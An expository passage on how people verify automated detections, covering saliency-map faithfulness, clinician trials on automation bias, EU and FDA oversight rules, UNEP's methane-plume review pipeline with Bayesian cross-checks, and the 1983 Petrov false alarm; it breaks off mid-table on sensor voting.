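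Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's result from the radiologists while they read the mammograms. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software acted as an independent reader. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. The AI could not bias the individual readings, and two radiologists could still independently find a cancer that it missed. This independence requires more meetings. In the version where the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, disputed cases rose by 38%. The AI's result can still influence the radiologists at the meeting, where they decide whether to call the woman back.

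### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* explains that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

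In the process-control experiment, experiencing errors did more than a warning, so awareness is a weak safeguard if it comes only from a warning in a manual. Article 14 sets no limit on how much wrong advice may lower an operator's hit rate. A provider could measure that effect with an experiment like the one by Taib and colleagues, and use the results to compare displays before selling the product.

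These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most diagnostic imaging software falls under the 2028 date because it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

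Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy mammography software in 2027 and keep using it without Article 14 ever applying. If the software is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

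## Whether explanations let people catch errors

Developers often add an explanation to a model's output so that people can judge whether to accept it. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture said to have influenced the output. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch.

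Their main example is a program that says whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must either solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws its path, the user can trace it in a few seconds and will notice if it runs through a wall. Suppose solving a maze takes time s, tracing a path takes time c, and the program is right in a share a of cases. Someone who traces first, and solves the maze only when the path turns out to be wrong, spends c + (1 − a)s on average. That is less than s if

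c < as.

Even an inaccurate program can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose the program is right in a share a of cases, the person alone is right in a share h, and the person can always tell whether the program's answer is right. Together they are right in a + (1 − a)h of cases, provided that the cases the program gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others. Fok and Weld calculate that someone who is right 80% of the time would reach 82% with a program that is right only 10% of the time.

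Fok and Weld also sorted 29 experimental comparisons by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. But they decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known, so the pattern fits their theory but doesn't independently test it. The five successes involved mazes and questions with written answers, not sensor data.

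A heat map gives an expert no reason to believe an AI's decision if she can't see anything abnormal in the area it highlights. Suppose software flags a CT scan for early pancreatic cancer and colours one end of the pancreas red. The radiologist looks there and sees healthy-looking tissue, as she would whether the alarm was right or wrong. The map could still expose a mistake if the red fell on the spine or on lettering in the corner of the image, where there can't be a pancreatic tumour.

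Fok and Weld expect even that to help only rarely. A model can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible on the map, which makes the reader more confident in the wrong answer. The map can also look absurd when the model is right, and the reader may then reject a correct alarm.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known explanation methods, also called Grad-CAM. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, layer after layer. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. In two of the networks in the paper, each grid had 14 by 14 cells.

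1. The network processes the image and gives a score y for a finding, such as a collapsed lung.
2. For every cell (i, j) of every grid k, the software calculates the gradient, which is how fast y would change if the cell's value A rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over the Z cells of each grid. The average is that grid's weight: α(k) = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A(i, j, k), summed over i and j.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and replaces negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) A(i, j, k)), summed over k.
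5. It stretches the result to the size of the image and colours it.

If two patterns appear in a cell with strengths 4 and 5 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the cell gets some colour. If the second strength were 10, the total would be −1 and the cell would stay blank. A cell that had no influence would also be blank, so a reader can't distinguish it from one with strong evidence against the finding.

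The map is also much coarser than it looks, because the smooth contours on the screen come from the stretching in the last step. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each of the 14 cells across the image covers 2.5 cm, which is wider than many lung nodules.

Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people could use Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM, to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers. This is useful for choosing between two models, but noticing that a model is wrong about one patient is a different task.

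### Testing the maps

A heat map can look convincing without depending on anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to see whether maps change when that learning is removed. The first replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, working from the output back towards the input. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains its reasoning should look very different from the map of a properly trained network.

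Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Grad-CAM failed, although it was the version that had helped people pick the stronger network, and so did Guided Backpropagation, which gives it its sharp detail. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that traces outlines. Maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised, but lost almost at once the information about which pixels counted for the answer and which against it.

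These results depend partly on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation on specially built tasks, such as images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. In a picture with only one object, a map will presumably tend to outline that object whatever the network has learned. Failing the 2018 tests therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing them is also only weak evidence that it works, because a map can change with training and still mark the wrong things.

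In 2022, researchers tested whether seven saliency-map methods highlighted the abnormality in chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was 66% for lung lesions, and small or irregular findings were generally the hardest to locate. For devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the network had an AUC of 0.97, yet the hottest point lay on the device in only 36% of images. The network may have relied on something other than the device, or the map may have misrepresented what the network relied on, and the comparison couldn't determine which. The maps also overlapped better with the reference outlines when the network was more confident, so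 they were least accurate in doubtful cases, where a reader would most want help.

Even a map that highlights the lesion doesn't show that the model relied on the lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a widely used set of brain scans in which software can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour. A model could use those parts and still produce a map centred on the tumour.

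A more direct test is to cover the marked area and see whether the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reviews the problems with this test. A grey patch makes the picture unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patch and not because of what it hides. Newer tests fill the covered area with more realistic content. The same review cites an experiment that removed the pixels each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods were hardly better than a random ranking.

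Test results for heat maps now differ by type of model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared the maps with misplaced boxes and with radiologists' outlines, then divided each image into 256 patches and covered them one at a time. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests. Every medical vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, failed at least one. A hospital that replaces an older classifier with one of these newer models might therefore get fluent answers but less reliable heat maps.

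A map that faithfully shows which parts of an image a model relied on can help developers find shortcuts, as it did when developers found that COVID-19 detectors were relying on the left and right markers on X-rays. But Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little when someone has to decide a single case. A radiologist who sees where the model found its evidence still has to find out whether the patient has a tumour.

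### Spectra, time series and methane plumes

A person reading a heat map over a medical image at least recognises the organ underneath. An explanation of a hyperspectral detection may instead be a chart showing which wavelength bands mattered. Software can make this chart by replacing each band in turn with its average value and measuring how much the detection score changes.

Neighbouring bands make such charts ambiguous. EMIT's 285 bands are about 7.5 nanometres apart, so two adjacent bands usually record almost the same brightness. Suppose a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Models with the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) then give the same score for every pixel. But the chart would show two equally important bands for the first model, one important band for the second, and one band raising the score while the other lowers it for the third. Masking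 a group of neighbouring bands together avoids much of this problem.

A chart of the wavelengths a detection depends on can give a geologist reason to doubt a kaolinite detection if it does not depend on the clay's absorption near 2,200 nanometres. A peak in the chart at 2,200 nanometres would not confirm the detection, because other clays absorb there too. Plotting the pixel's full spectrum beside a laboratory spectrum of kaolinite is a better check and takes less time than interpreting the chart.

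When a decision is based on readings from several sensors over time, an explanation has to identify both the moment and the sensor that mattered. A plant controller who knows only that something odd happened at 14:03 still has to work out which of 40 instruments to check. In 2020, Ismail and colleagues tested existing explanation methods on artificial recordings in which they knew where the signal was. Across several types of network, the methods did not reliably identify the informative sensor at the informative moment, mainly because they did not separate time from sensor. Results improved considerably when the team scored each moment first and then each sensor within it.

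An explanation can be easier for an expert to check if it names physical quantities. *Explainable Comparison of Feature-Based and Deep Learning Models* (Kurchaba and Schuit, 2026) examines software that looks for large methane leaks in data from TROPOMI, a satellite instrument whose pixels are roughly 7 by 5.5 km. A neural network picks out anything shaped like a plume. Many of these detections are false, because bright ground, coastlines or dust can distort the methane measurement. A second model therefore tries to separate real plumes from artifacts, and two experts check each remaining detection before it appears on a European public website.

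For this second step, Kurchaba and Schuit compared networks that process images with models that use quantities designed by experts, such as the plume's shape or its angle to the wind. They trained both kinds on 8,883 examples. On 562 other examples, the best image network had an AUC of 0.939 and the best model using expert-designed quantities had 0.929. In cross-validation, where plumes outnumbered artifacts by about two to one, the best model using expert-designed quantities scored higher, at 0.908 versus 0.888 for the best image network. Using quantities that an expert can understand therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all.

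They then used SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the output, averaged over many combinations of the other inputs. One of the most influential inputs was the correlation between methane and airborne particles around the plume. A high correlation suggests that dust or smoke produced the apparent methane. An expert can check this in moments by comparing the methane and particle maps, so this kind of explanation can pass Fok and Weld's test.

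But the most influential input was the first network's confidence score. The image-based model also relied most on the layer containing this score. An expert who reads that a detection is probably real because an earlier network was confident learns nothing she can verify. Kurchaba and Schuit did not test whether SHAP helped experts catch false plumes.

### Experiments with clinicians

The largest of the experiments discussed here found that explanations did little to help people catch errors. Jabbour and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2023, gave 457 hospital clinicians written case histories with chest X-rays and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers had biased some models, for example so that one always diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered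 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI's ratings, then with the ratings and Grad-CAM heat maps, at intervals of at least a month. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope reports that, when the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%) without heat maps and in 32 of 180 (18%) with them. When they formed an opinion before seeing the AI's rating, they wrongly changed their opinion in 34% of altered cases without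 heat maps and 17% with them.

The least experienced readers improved most. Their rate of following altered ratings fell from 42% to 20%, while the most experienced readers' rate fell from 30% to about 17%. But each group had only two people, so one cautious reader could have changed a group's figures considerably.

The order of the sessions is a more serious problem. All six radiologists saw the heat maps last, on their third reading of the same images. Although a month is long enough to forget many mammograms, by then the readers had also had more practice at disagreeing with this AI. Half of them should have seen the heat maps before the plain ratings. The adjusted analysis also shows a smaller effect than the raw counts. In that analysis, the odds of following a wrong rating fell to 0.56 times their former level, which would reduce 36% to about 24%, not 18%.

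The researchers created errors by changing ratings that the model had already produced, which may have made the errors unusually easy to catch. If the heat maps still came from the model's original calculation, a map strongly highlighting a lump could appear beside a rating that had been made milder, and a reader could notice the mismatch. When a model makes its own mistake, the rating and the map come from the same faulty calculation, so they will often agree.

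That may be part of why the two experiments disagree, but their participants also differed. Pesapane and colleagues tested specialists on images they read every day, while most of the clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment were hospital doctors who were not radiologists. Specialists are more likely to recognise when a heat map highlights the wrong place. The *JAMA* experiment had far more participants, and its result is more relevant to biased models because the AI's errors followed a consistent pattern. The mammography result is a reason to run a larger trial with a randomised order.

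Heat maps made little difference in most other experiments. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with it, then to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps equals one extra correct scan for every five surgeons, and was not statistically significant. These surgeons also saw the heat maps last, so any benefit from practice should have made the maps look more helpful than they were. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

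In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy on 912 lung CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they used Grad-CAM heatmaps, and they read about 25% faster. But each of them had already read every image once without the heatmaps, and people tend to be faster and more accurate on a second reading anyway.

### Similar cases, stated uncertainty and track records

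Instead of a heat map, software can show similar past cases and their outcomes. In one image-classification experiment that Fok and Weld list, people who saw the nearest matches did better than people or AI alone, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better. Past cases are easiest to use when the person can see the resemblance. A radiologist can't judge whether two normal-looking pancreases share the features the software uses.

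The outcomes of the similar cases could still indicate how uncertain a prediction is. If 8 of the 20 most similar patients later developed cancer, the patient's risk might be about 40%. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. The estimate will also be too high if cancer is more common among the archive's patients than among the clinic's.

A stated probability is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the alarms labelled 70% are right. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heat map alone did not make radiologists more accurate on suspicious breast findings. A heat map with the AI's certainty improved accuracy by 2.8%, and the certainty most influenced whether radiologists changed their minds. They found the map unintuitive because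 it mostly marked the edge of a lump, while they were looking at features of the lump itself. But stated certainty did not help in the coloured-dot experiments.

Certainty helps the operator choose a policy for when to rely on the AI, but it doesn't let anyone verify a particular alarm. Fok and Weld propose judging operators by that policy instead of by how each case turns out. They define reliance as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. They compare this with photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it tends to fail. An operator who can't see the pattern behind an alarm could learn similar exceptions, such as a radar viewing angle that was missing from the training data, but only if someone has measured where the model fails. An explanation of a single case can't provide that measurement.

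### The FDA's rule on decision-support software

US law also asks whether a professional can check the software's advice, but only for some kinds of software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026 and that is not legally binding. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

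- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

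Software that analyses a scan fails the first criterion, so even a good heat map can't exempt it from regulation. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that highlights abnormalities in images, uses a near-infrared camera to check for bleeding in the brain, or diagnoses meningitis from the spectrum of spinal fluid. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also concludes that the FDA still oversees any function that analyses medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations.

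Whether software must meet device requirements depends on its input. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. Software that recommends a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can avoid device requirements in practice, but not if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

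The FDA recommends that software meeting the other criteria come with a plain-language account of its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The professional should also see which patient information the software used and whether any was missing. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for caution, especially under time pressure. It does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet the last criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. According to the National Law Review, a version of the guidance issued earlier in January had removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third criterion. The current version deletes more references to urgency from that criterion, although some examples still mention urgency under both the third and last criteria.

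In the US, software that interprets scans counts as a medical device whether or not a doctor can check each answer, so the FDA can require evidence, often before the software goes on sale, that it is safe and effective. Regulation therefore relies more on the software's tested performance than on a doctor's ability to review its reasoning.

Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is easier than verifying the recommendation, even where the last criterion decides the matter. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram by analysing the patient's records, including the written report but not the image. The software fails that criterion because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the validation data, or the main variables behind each recommendation. Disclosing these could help a doctor judge whether the software suits her patients.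 But most of the explanations in Fok and Weld's failed cases were also lists of influential variables, and they did not help people notice wrong answers.

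## Checking a detection against other sensors

An operator who can't see what set off an alarm can still check it with a different physical method. For example, a screener can swab a flagged laptop for explosives without knowing what the X-ray software reacted to. The scanner measures absorption and the swab picks up chemical traces, so few harmless items should set off both alarms. Two alarms together therefore justify much more confidence than either does alone.

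Bayes' rule gives the size of the gain. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of a target divided by the probability of no target. Each alarm multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the test's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of first test × ratio of second test.

The detector in the 2022 baggage experiment had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 9%, which gives a ratio of 8.3. If 1% of bags contain explosives, the odds before any test are 1 to 99. An alarm raises them to 8.3 to 99, a probability of about 8%. Suppose a swab test reacts to 80% of explosives and 4% of harmless bags, a ratio of 20. A positive swab then raises the odds to 166 to 99, or about 63%.

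This multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent. The swab's ratio should be calculated among bags that have already set off the scanner. Suppose a tenth of the scanner's false alarms come from a cosmetic that always sets off the swab too. The swab then reacts to 13.6% of the harmless bags that reach it instead of 4%, its ratio drops to about 6, and the probability after two alarms is 33%. If the swab reacts to harmless bags that set off the scanner as often as it does to real explosives, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays near 8%. The operator sees the same two alarms in every case, so only tests on many flagged bags with known contents can show which figure applies.

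The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) relies on cross-checking to find methane leaks. Its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which began a pilot phase in 2023, alerts governments and companies to large leaks that satellites detect. According to UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions*, analysts first use coarse instruments that cover much of the globe every day, such as TROPOMI, to identify a region with high methane. They then search sharper images of the region, or point satellites such as the Italian PRISMA and the German EnMAP at it, to find the facility responsible.

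### How ground can look like gas

PRISMA, EnMAP and NASA's EMIT are all hyperspectral. For each pixel, the matched filter turns the brightnesses in many bands into one number, an estimate of how much extra methane lies in the light's path:

score = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹t / (tᵀΣ⁻¹t).

Here x is the pixel's list of brightnesses and μ is the average list for the background. The matrix Σ describes how much each band varies across the background and how closely the bands vary together. The methane signature t is the change in brightness that one unit of the gas would cause. Subtracting μ gives the pixel's difference from the background average, and Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences that are common in the background. Multiplying by t measures how closely the result matches the methane signature. The denominator scales the score so that a pixel equal to μ + 3t scores exactly 3.

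A simplified example has two bands, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A unit of methane darkens the first band by 1 and does not change the second. The score simplifies to 0.8d₂ − d₁, where d₁ and d₂ are the pixel's differences from the average. Dark soil that lowers both bands by 2 scores only 0.4, because the filter is fitted to a background in which the two bands usually darken together. A pixel that is darker by 2 in the first band alone scores 2, whether methane or the ground darkened it.

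*Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) lists roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and desert dunes among the common mimics of methane. Asphalt and plastics contain carbon–hydrogen bonds, as methane does, and absorb light at nearby wavelengths. Some minerals, such as calcite, also absorb there. A road through a desert also takes up little of the scene, so it has little influence on μ and Σ, and the filter does not discount it.

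The mimics are so common that a simple threshold on the filter's score is useless for monitoring. Růžička and colleagues tested several methods on 200 full EMIT images, each covering about 75 by 75 km, in which analysts had marked 311 plumes. The networks took the filter's map and an ordinary colour picture as input.

| Method | Plumes found, of 311 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the filter's score | 225 | 79,273 |
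| Earlier type of network, using an older filter | 137 | 5,789 |
| One new network, using a better filter | 213 | 3,565 |
| Average of five new networks | 207 | 1,501 |

The reported 74% cut in false detections compares the last row with the second. Part of that cut comes from the better filter, although Růžička and colleagues credit it to averaging the networks. Averaging alone cut false detections by 58%, from 3,565 to 1,501. The five networks have the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting points and the randomness of training. Averaging them removes mistakes that only one or two of them make. If a road looks like methane in the map they share and all five mistake it for a plume, averaging can't remove the error. Even the average of five gave about seven false detections for every plume it found.

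### From proposal to notification

UNEP uses the five-network version every day. The networks outline possible plumes on each new image, and an analyst confirms or redraws the outlines that look real and deletes the rest with one click. Confirmed plumes go through an internal review. In the validated archive that supplied the training data, at least two analysts had independently verified each detection, and a third had confirmed any plume that led to a notification. After the internal review, UNEP sends the government the plume's location, time, estimated size, satellite image and probable operator. It also notifies the operator directly if the company belongs to UNEP's oil and gas partnership.

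In eleven months, the networks processed about 25,000 hyperspectral images. Analysts verified 2,851 of the possible leaks they flagged, and UNEP sent notifications about 834 of the verified leaks.

The analysts start from the matched-filter map, which is also the networks' main input. A second analyst who looks at the same map can catch a careless first one, but a solar panel that looks like methane on the map may fool both. The stronger checks come from other data:

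- **Wind.** A plume should stretch downwind from its source. If false plumes point in random directions, one in six will lie within 30 degrees of the wind by chance, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most about 6. It is worth less over dunes, because the wind shapes many of them.
- **A plausible source.** Analysts overlay maps of known infrastructure and sharp aerial or satellite pictures. A plume that starts at a gas compressor is more believable than one that starts in an empty field.
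- **Earlier and later passes.** A road or a patch of calcite produces much the same false signal every time, while a real plume changes shape with the wind and disappears when the leak stops. Růžička and colleagues consider this comparison important for weak or uncertain plumes.
- **Other satellites.** A second instrument has its own noise, so it can rule out a sensor glitch. But EMIT, PRISMA and EnMAP all measure reflected sunlight at similar wavelengths, and the same material on the ground can mislead all three.

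The most independent check is for someone to inspect the site. After a notification in Oman, the operator traced the emissions to a faulty valve and a leaking pipe and repaired both within 48 hours. In Libya, an operator found that wind had blown out a flare, and relit it. Such reports are rare. According to The Standard's *Data-driven action key in reducing methane emissions*, only 12% of MARS alerts received a response in 2025, up from 1% a year earlier, so UNEP never hears what caused most of the plumes in its alerts.

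### Why an alarm means more at a known leak

UNEP uses a separate model for Sentinel-2 and Landsat, satellites that together provide free images of most places every two days but record only a few broad bands. In *Artificial intelligence for methane detection*, Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe how the model compares each image with an earlier, cloud-free one of the same place and takes account of the wind. They tested it on 43,529 images from 2024, using analysts' verdicts as the correct answers.

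| | Sites in the training data | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Images that contain a plume | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| Hit rate | 79% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 8% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Alarms that are correct | 41% | 13% |

The model performs almost equally well in both columns, but an alarm at a familiar site is three times as likely to be right. Nearly all of that difference comes from the prior odds, since plumes were about four times as common there. An analyst is right to trust an alarm more at a site with a history of leaks.

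Problems start if analysts also use the same history to choose where to look. In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026) warn that analysts with limited time concentrate on areas with earlier detections, and may be readier to confirm a doubtful plume near equipment that could be its source. The archive then fills with plumes at known sites. Anyone who estimates prior odds from that archive will set them too low for new sites, and a model trained on it may have the same bias. For this reason, UNEP left location out of the inputs to its hyperspectral networks, although including it had reduced false alarms.

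Sorting images by the model's score greatly reduces the number an analyst has to review. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues calculate that an analyst without the model would have to search 22 times as many images to find 500 of the 1,813 plumes in the test. That is about 12,000 images in random order, compared with about 550 using the model. However, those 500 plumes are the easiest ones. Finding 79% of the plumes means reviewing every alarm at the standard threshold, about 4,400 images, compared with some 34,000 in random order. This roughly eightfold reduction still lets a team of five do work that would otherwise need dozens of people.

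Between January 2024 and February 2026, the model's detections led to 2,776 notifications about 458 sources in 25 countries. Analysts checked every notification before it was sent, partly because no complete database lists who owns each facility.

### What reviewers miss

Analysts who saw only the plumes a model had outlined would never find the ones it missed, so UNEP's analysts also search the images themselves. In the eleven months of hyperspectral monitoring, they found 1,076 leaks that the networks had not proposed, 27% of all the leaks they verified. Most were smaller than the ones the networks found. The networks did worst on coal mines, where they found 63% of the verified leaks, compared with 79% in oil and gas. The training data contained few coal examples, and many mines are in mountains, where plumes take different shapes.

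The true share of missed leaks is probably higher, because the count excludes leaks that neither the networks nor an analyst noticed. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) gives a similar figure for UNEP's AI tools as a whole, which flagged 80–85% of confirmed detections before expert review. That percentage also excludes leaks that both the tools and the experts missed.

Reviewers can also run out of time. By the end of the eleven months, analysts had rejected about 28,700 of the networks' proposals, ten for every leak they confirmed, and nearly 113,000 more were waiting. UNRIC states that analysts verify every AI detection before UNEP sends a notification. This protects companies from false accusations, but it also means that UNEP sends no notification about a real leak that is still in the queue. If only 1% of the waiting proposals were real, the queue would contain more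 than 1,100 plumes. When an analyst mistakenly deletes a real leak with one click, it is recorded as a false alarm by the model, which hides the analyst's mistake.

People working from the images alone miss plumes too. In a 2026 paper, Růžička and Thompson's team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory added a second test to a network that recognises the shapes of plumes. The software picks 40 points inside a suspected plume, pairs each with similar ground outside it, and divides one spectrum by the other. This should largely cancel out the colour of the ground, leaving the absorption of whatever gas is in the plume. The software then compares that absorption with methane's known signature.

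This test uses the same measurements as the network, but the two tend to make different mistakes. A dune can be shaped like a plume without having methane's absorption pattern, and many mineral patches that absorb like methane aren't shaped like one. A second test can therefore be fairly independent even when it uses the same instrument, although a fault in the detector could affect both.

In its first three months, the combined system found 43 large methane plumes without human review and, according to the team, with almost no false alarms. When the team ran it on two years of old images, it found 157 plumes that analysts had left out. The team estimates from this that analysts may have left out at least 25% of large plumes because of confirmation bias, ambiguous images and deliberate caution. This estimate assumes that the spectral test was right about those 157 plumes.

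Accepting every extra detection as a leak that humans missed would be risky. In *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral data*, Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026) ran a different model on 1,084 EMIT images. It found 84% of the plumes in NASA's hand-made catalogue, but a third of its 2,210 detections were not in the catalogue. They then ran it on 20,000 images in which NASA expected few plumes. It reported 1,513 plumes, and a spectral test supported only 355 of them. The rest may include some weak leaks, but most were over hills or dense forest, which suggests that many were false detections caused by the terrain.

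Aircraft provide a better comparison because they fly lower and take much sharper pictures. In one test by Batchu and colleagues, an aircraft that flew within 30 minutes of the satellite found five plumes. Only three were still visible after the researchers blurred the aircraft's data to EMIT's resolution, and the model found two of those three, with no false alarms. Three plumes are too few to estimate an error rate, but blurring the data shows which leaks the model missed and which the satellite could not have resolved.

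### When the other sensor shows nothing

It is also evidence when a second sensor does not detect a target. The likelihood ratio is (1 − h)/(1 − f), where h is the sensor's hit rate and f is its false alarm rate. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the sensor would have detected the target in that day's conditions.

Suppose a company reports that it has repaired a leak, an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that it is still leaking, and the next satellite image shows no plume. If the satellite detects such leaks 90% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 8%, an image without a plume is only 0.11 times as likely if the leak continues as if it has been repaired. The chance that it is still leaking falls to about 10%. On a windy day, when the gas disperses quickly, the satellite might detect the same leak only 20% of the time. The ratio would then be 0.87, and the chance would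 fall only to about 47%. Using the satellite's average detection rate for both days would give the analyst the wrong probability each time.

UNEP uses satellite images without methane plumes to confirm repairs. In *Observation-conditioned probability of detection for satellite methane point sources*, Montesino-SanMartin, Mateo-García and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the chance of detecting a plume separately for each observation. They insert simulated plumes of different sizes into real images and record how often the usual procedure finds them. Wind speed and image noise usually affect detection most.

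The same question arose during the Cold War with rule-based software. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, whose satellites looked for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had looked like exhaust.

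The computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating, but the system was new, and Petrov knew it had technical problems. He told the BBC in 2013 that another group of operators had registered no missiles, although procedure required him to rely on the computer.

The rest of Petrov's judgment was inference. In a 1999 interview, he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This was an argument about American strategy that he could not check that night. It was reasonable, since a real attack was much less likely to involve five launches than hundreds, but it would have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike. He told the BBC that he had never been certain and put the odds at 50-50.

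Ground radar did not confirm the launches, as popular accounts often mention, but this was weak evidence when Petrov had to decide. Radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, and missiles from the United States would have needed many minutes to rise above it. At first, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a detection had a likelihood ratio close to 1. It became strong evidence against an attack only later, when radar should have been able to detect the missiles. Petrov recalled waiting 23 minutes before he realised that nothing had happened.

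The four later launch reports also added little, because the same sunlight may have caused all five, in which case they were not independent warnings. A methane analyst who suspects a repeated mistake like this can wait for the next satellite pass, when the sun and wind will be different, but Petrov could not wait. The Soviet Union later added early-warning satellites in a different orbit, where they watched from another angle, so that a single reflection was less likely to cause a false detection on all the satellites.

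## Checking telemetry for physical consistency

A refinery controller cannot see how much liquid is inside a steel tower, and a pilot cannot see the angle at which air meets the wing. Both depend on telemetry, the readings that remote instruments send. Software can check these readings without direct observation because physics limits which combinations are possible. For example, if liquid flows into a closed tank and none flows out, a falling level reading must be wrong.

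### Duplicate sensors and voting

The simplest test is to compare readings from duplicate sensors. If two pressure sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, software can take the middle value. Readings of 44, 45 and 70 bar give 45, so the broken sensor doesn't distort the result.

Engineers also use voting to decide when a safety system should shut a plant down. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and that the sensors fail independently.

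| Rule for shutting down | Dangerous pressure missed | False shutdown |
|---|---|---|
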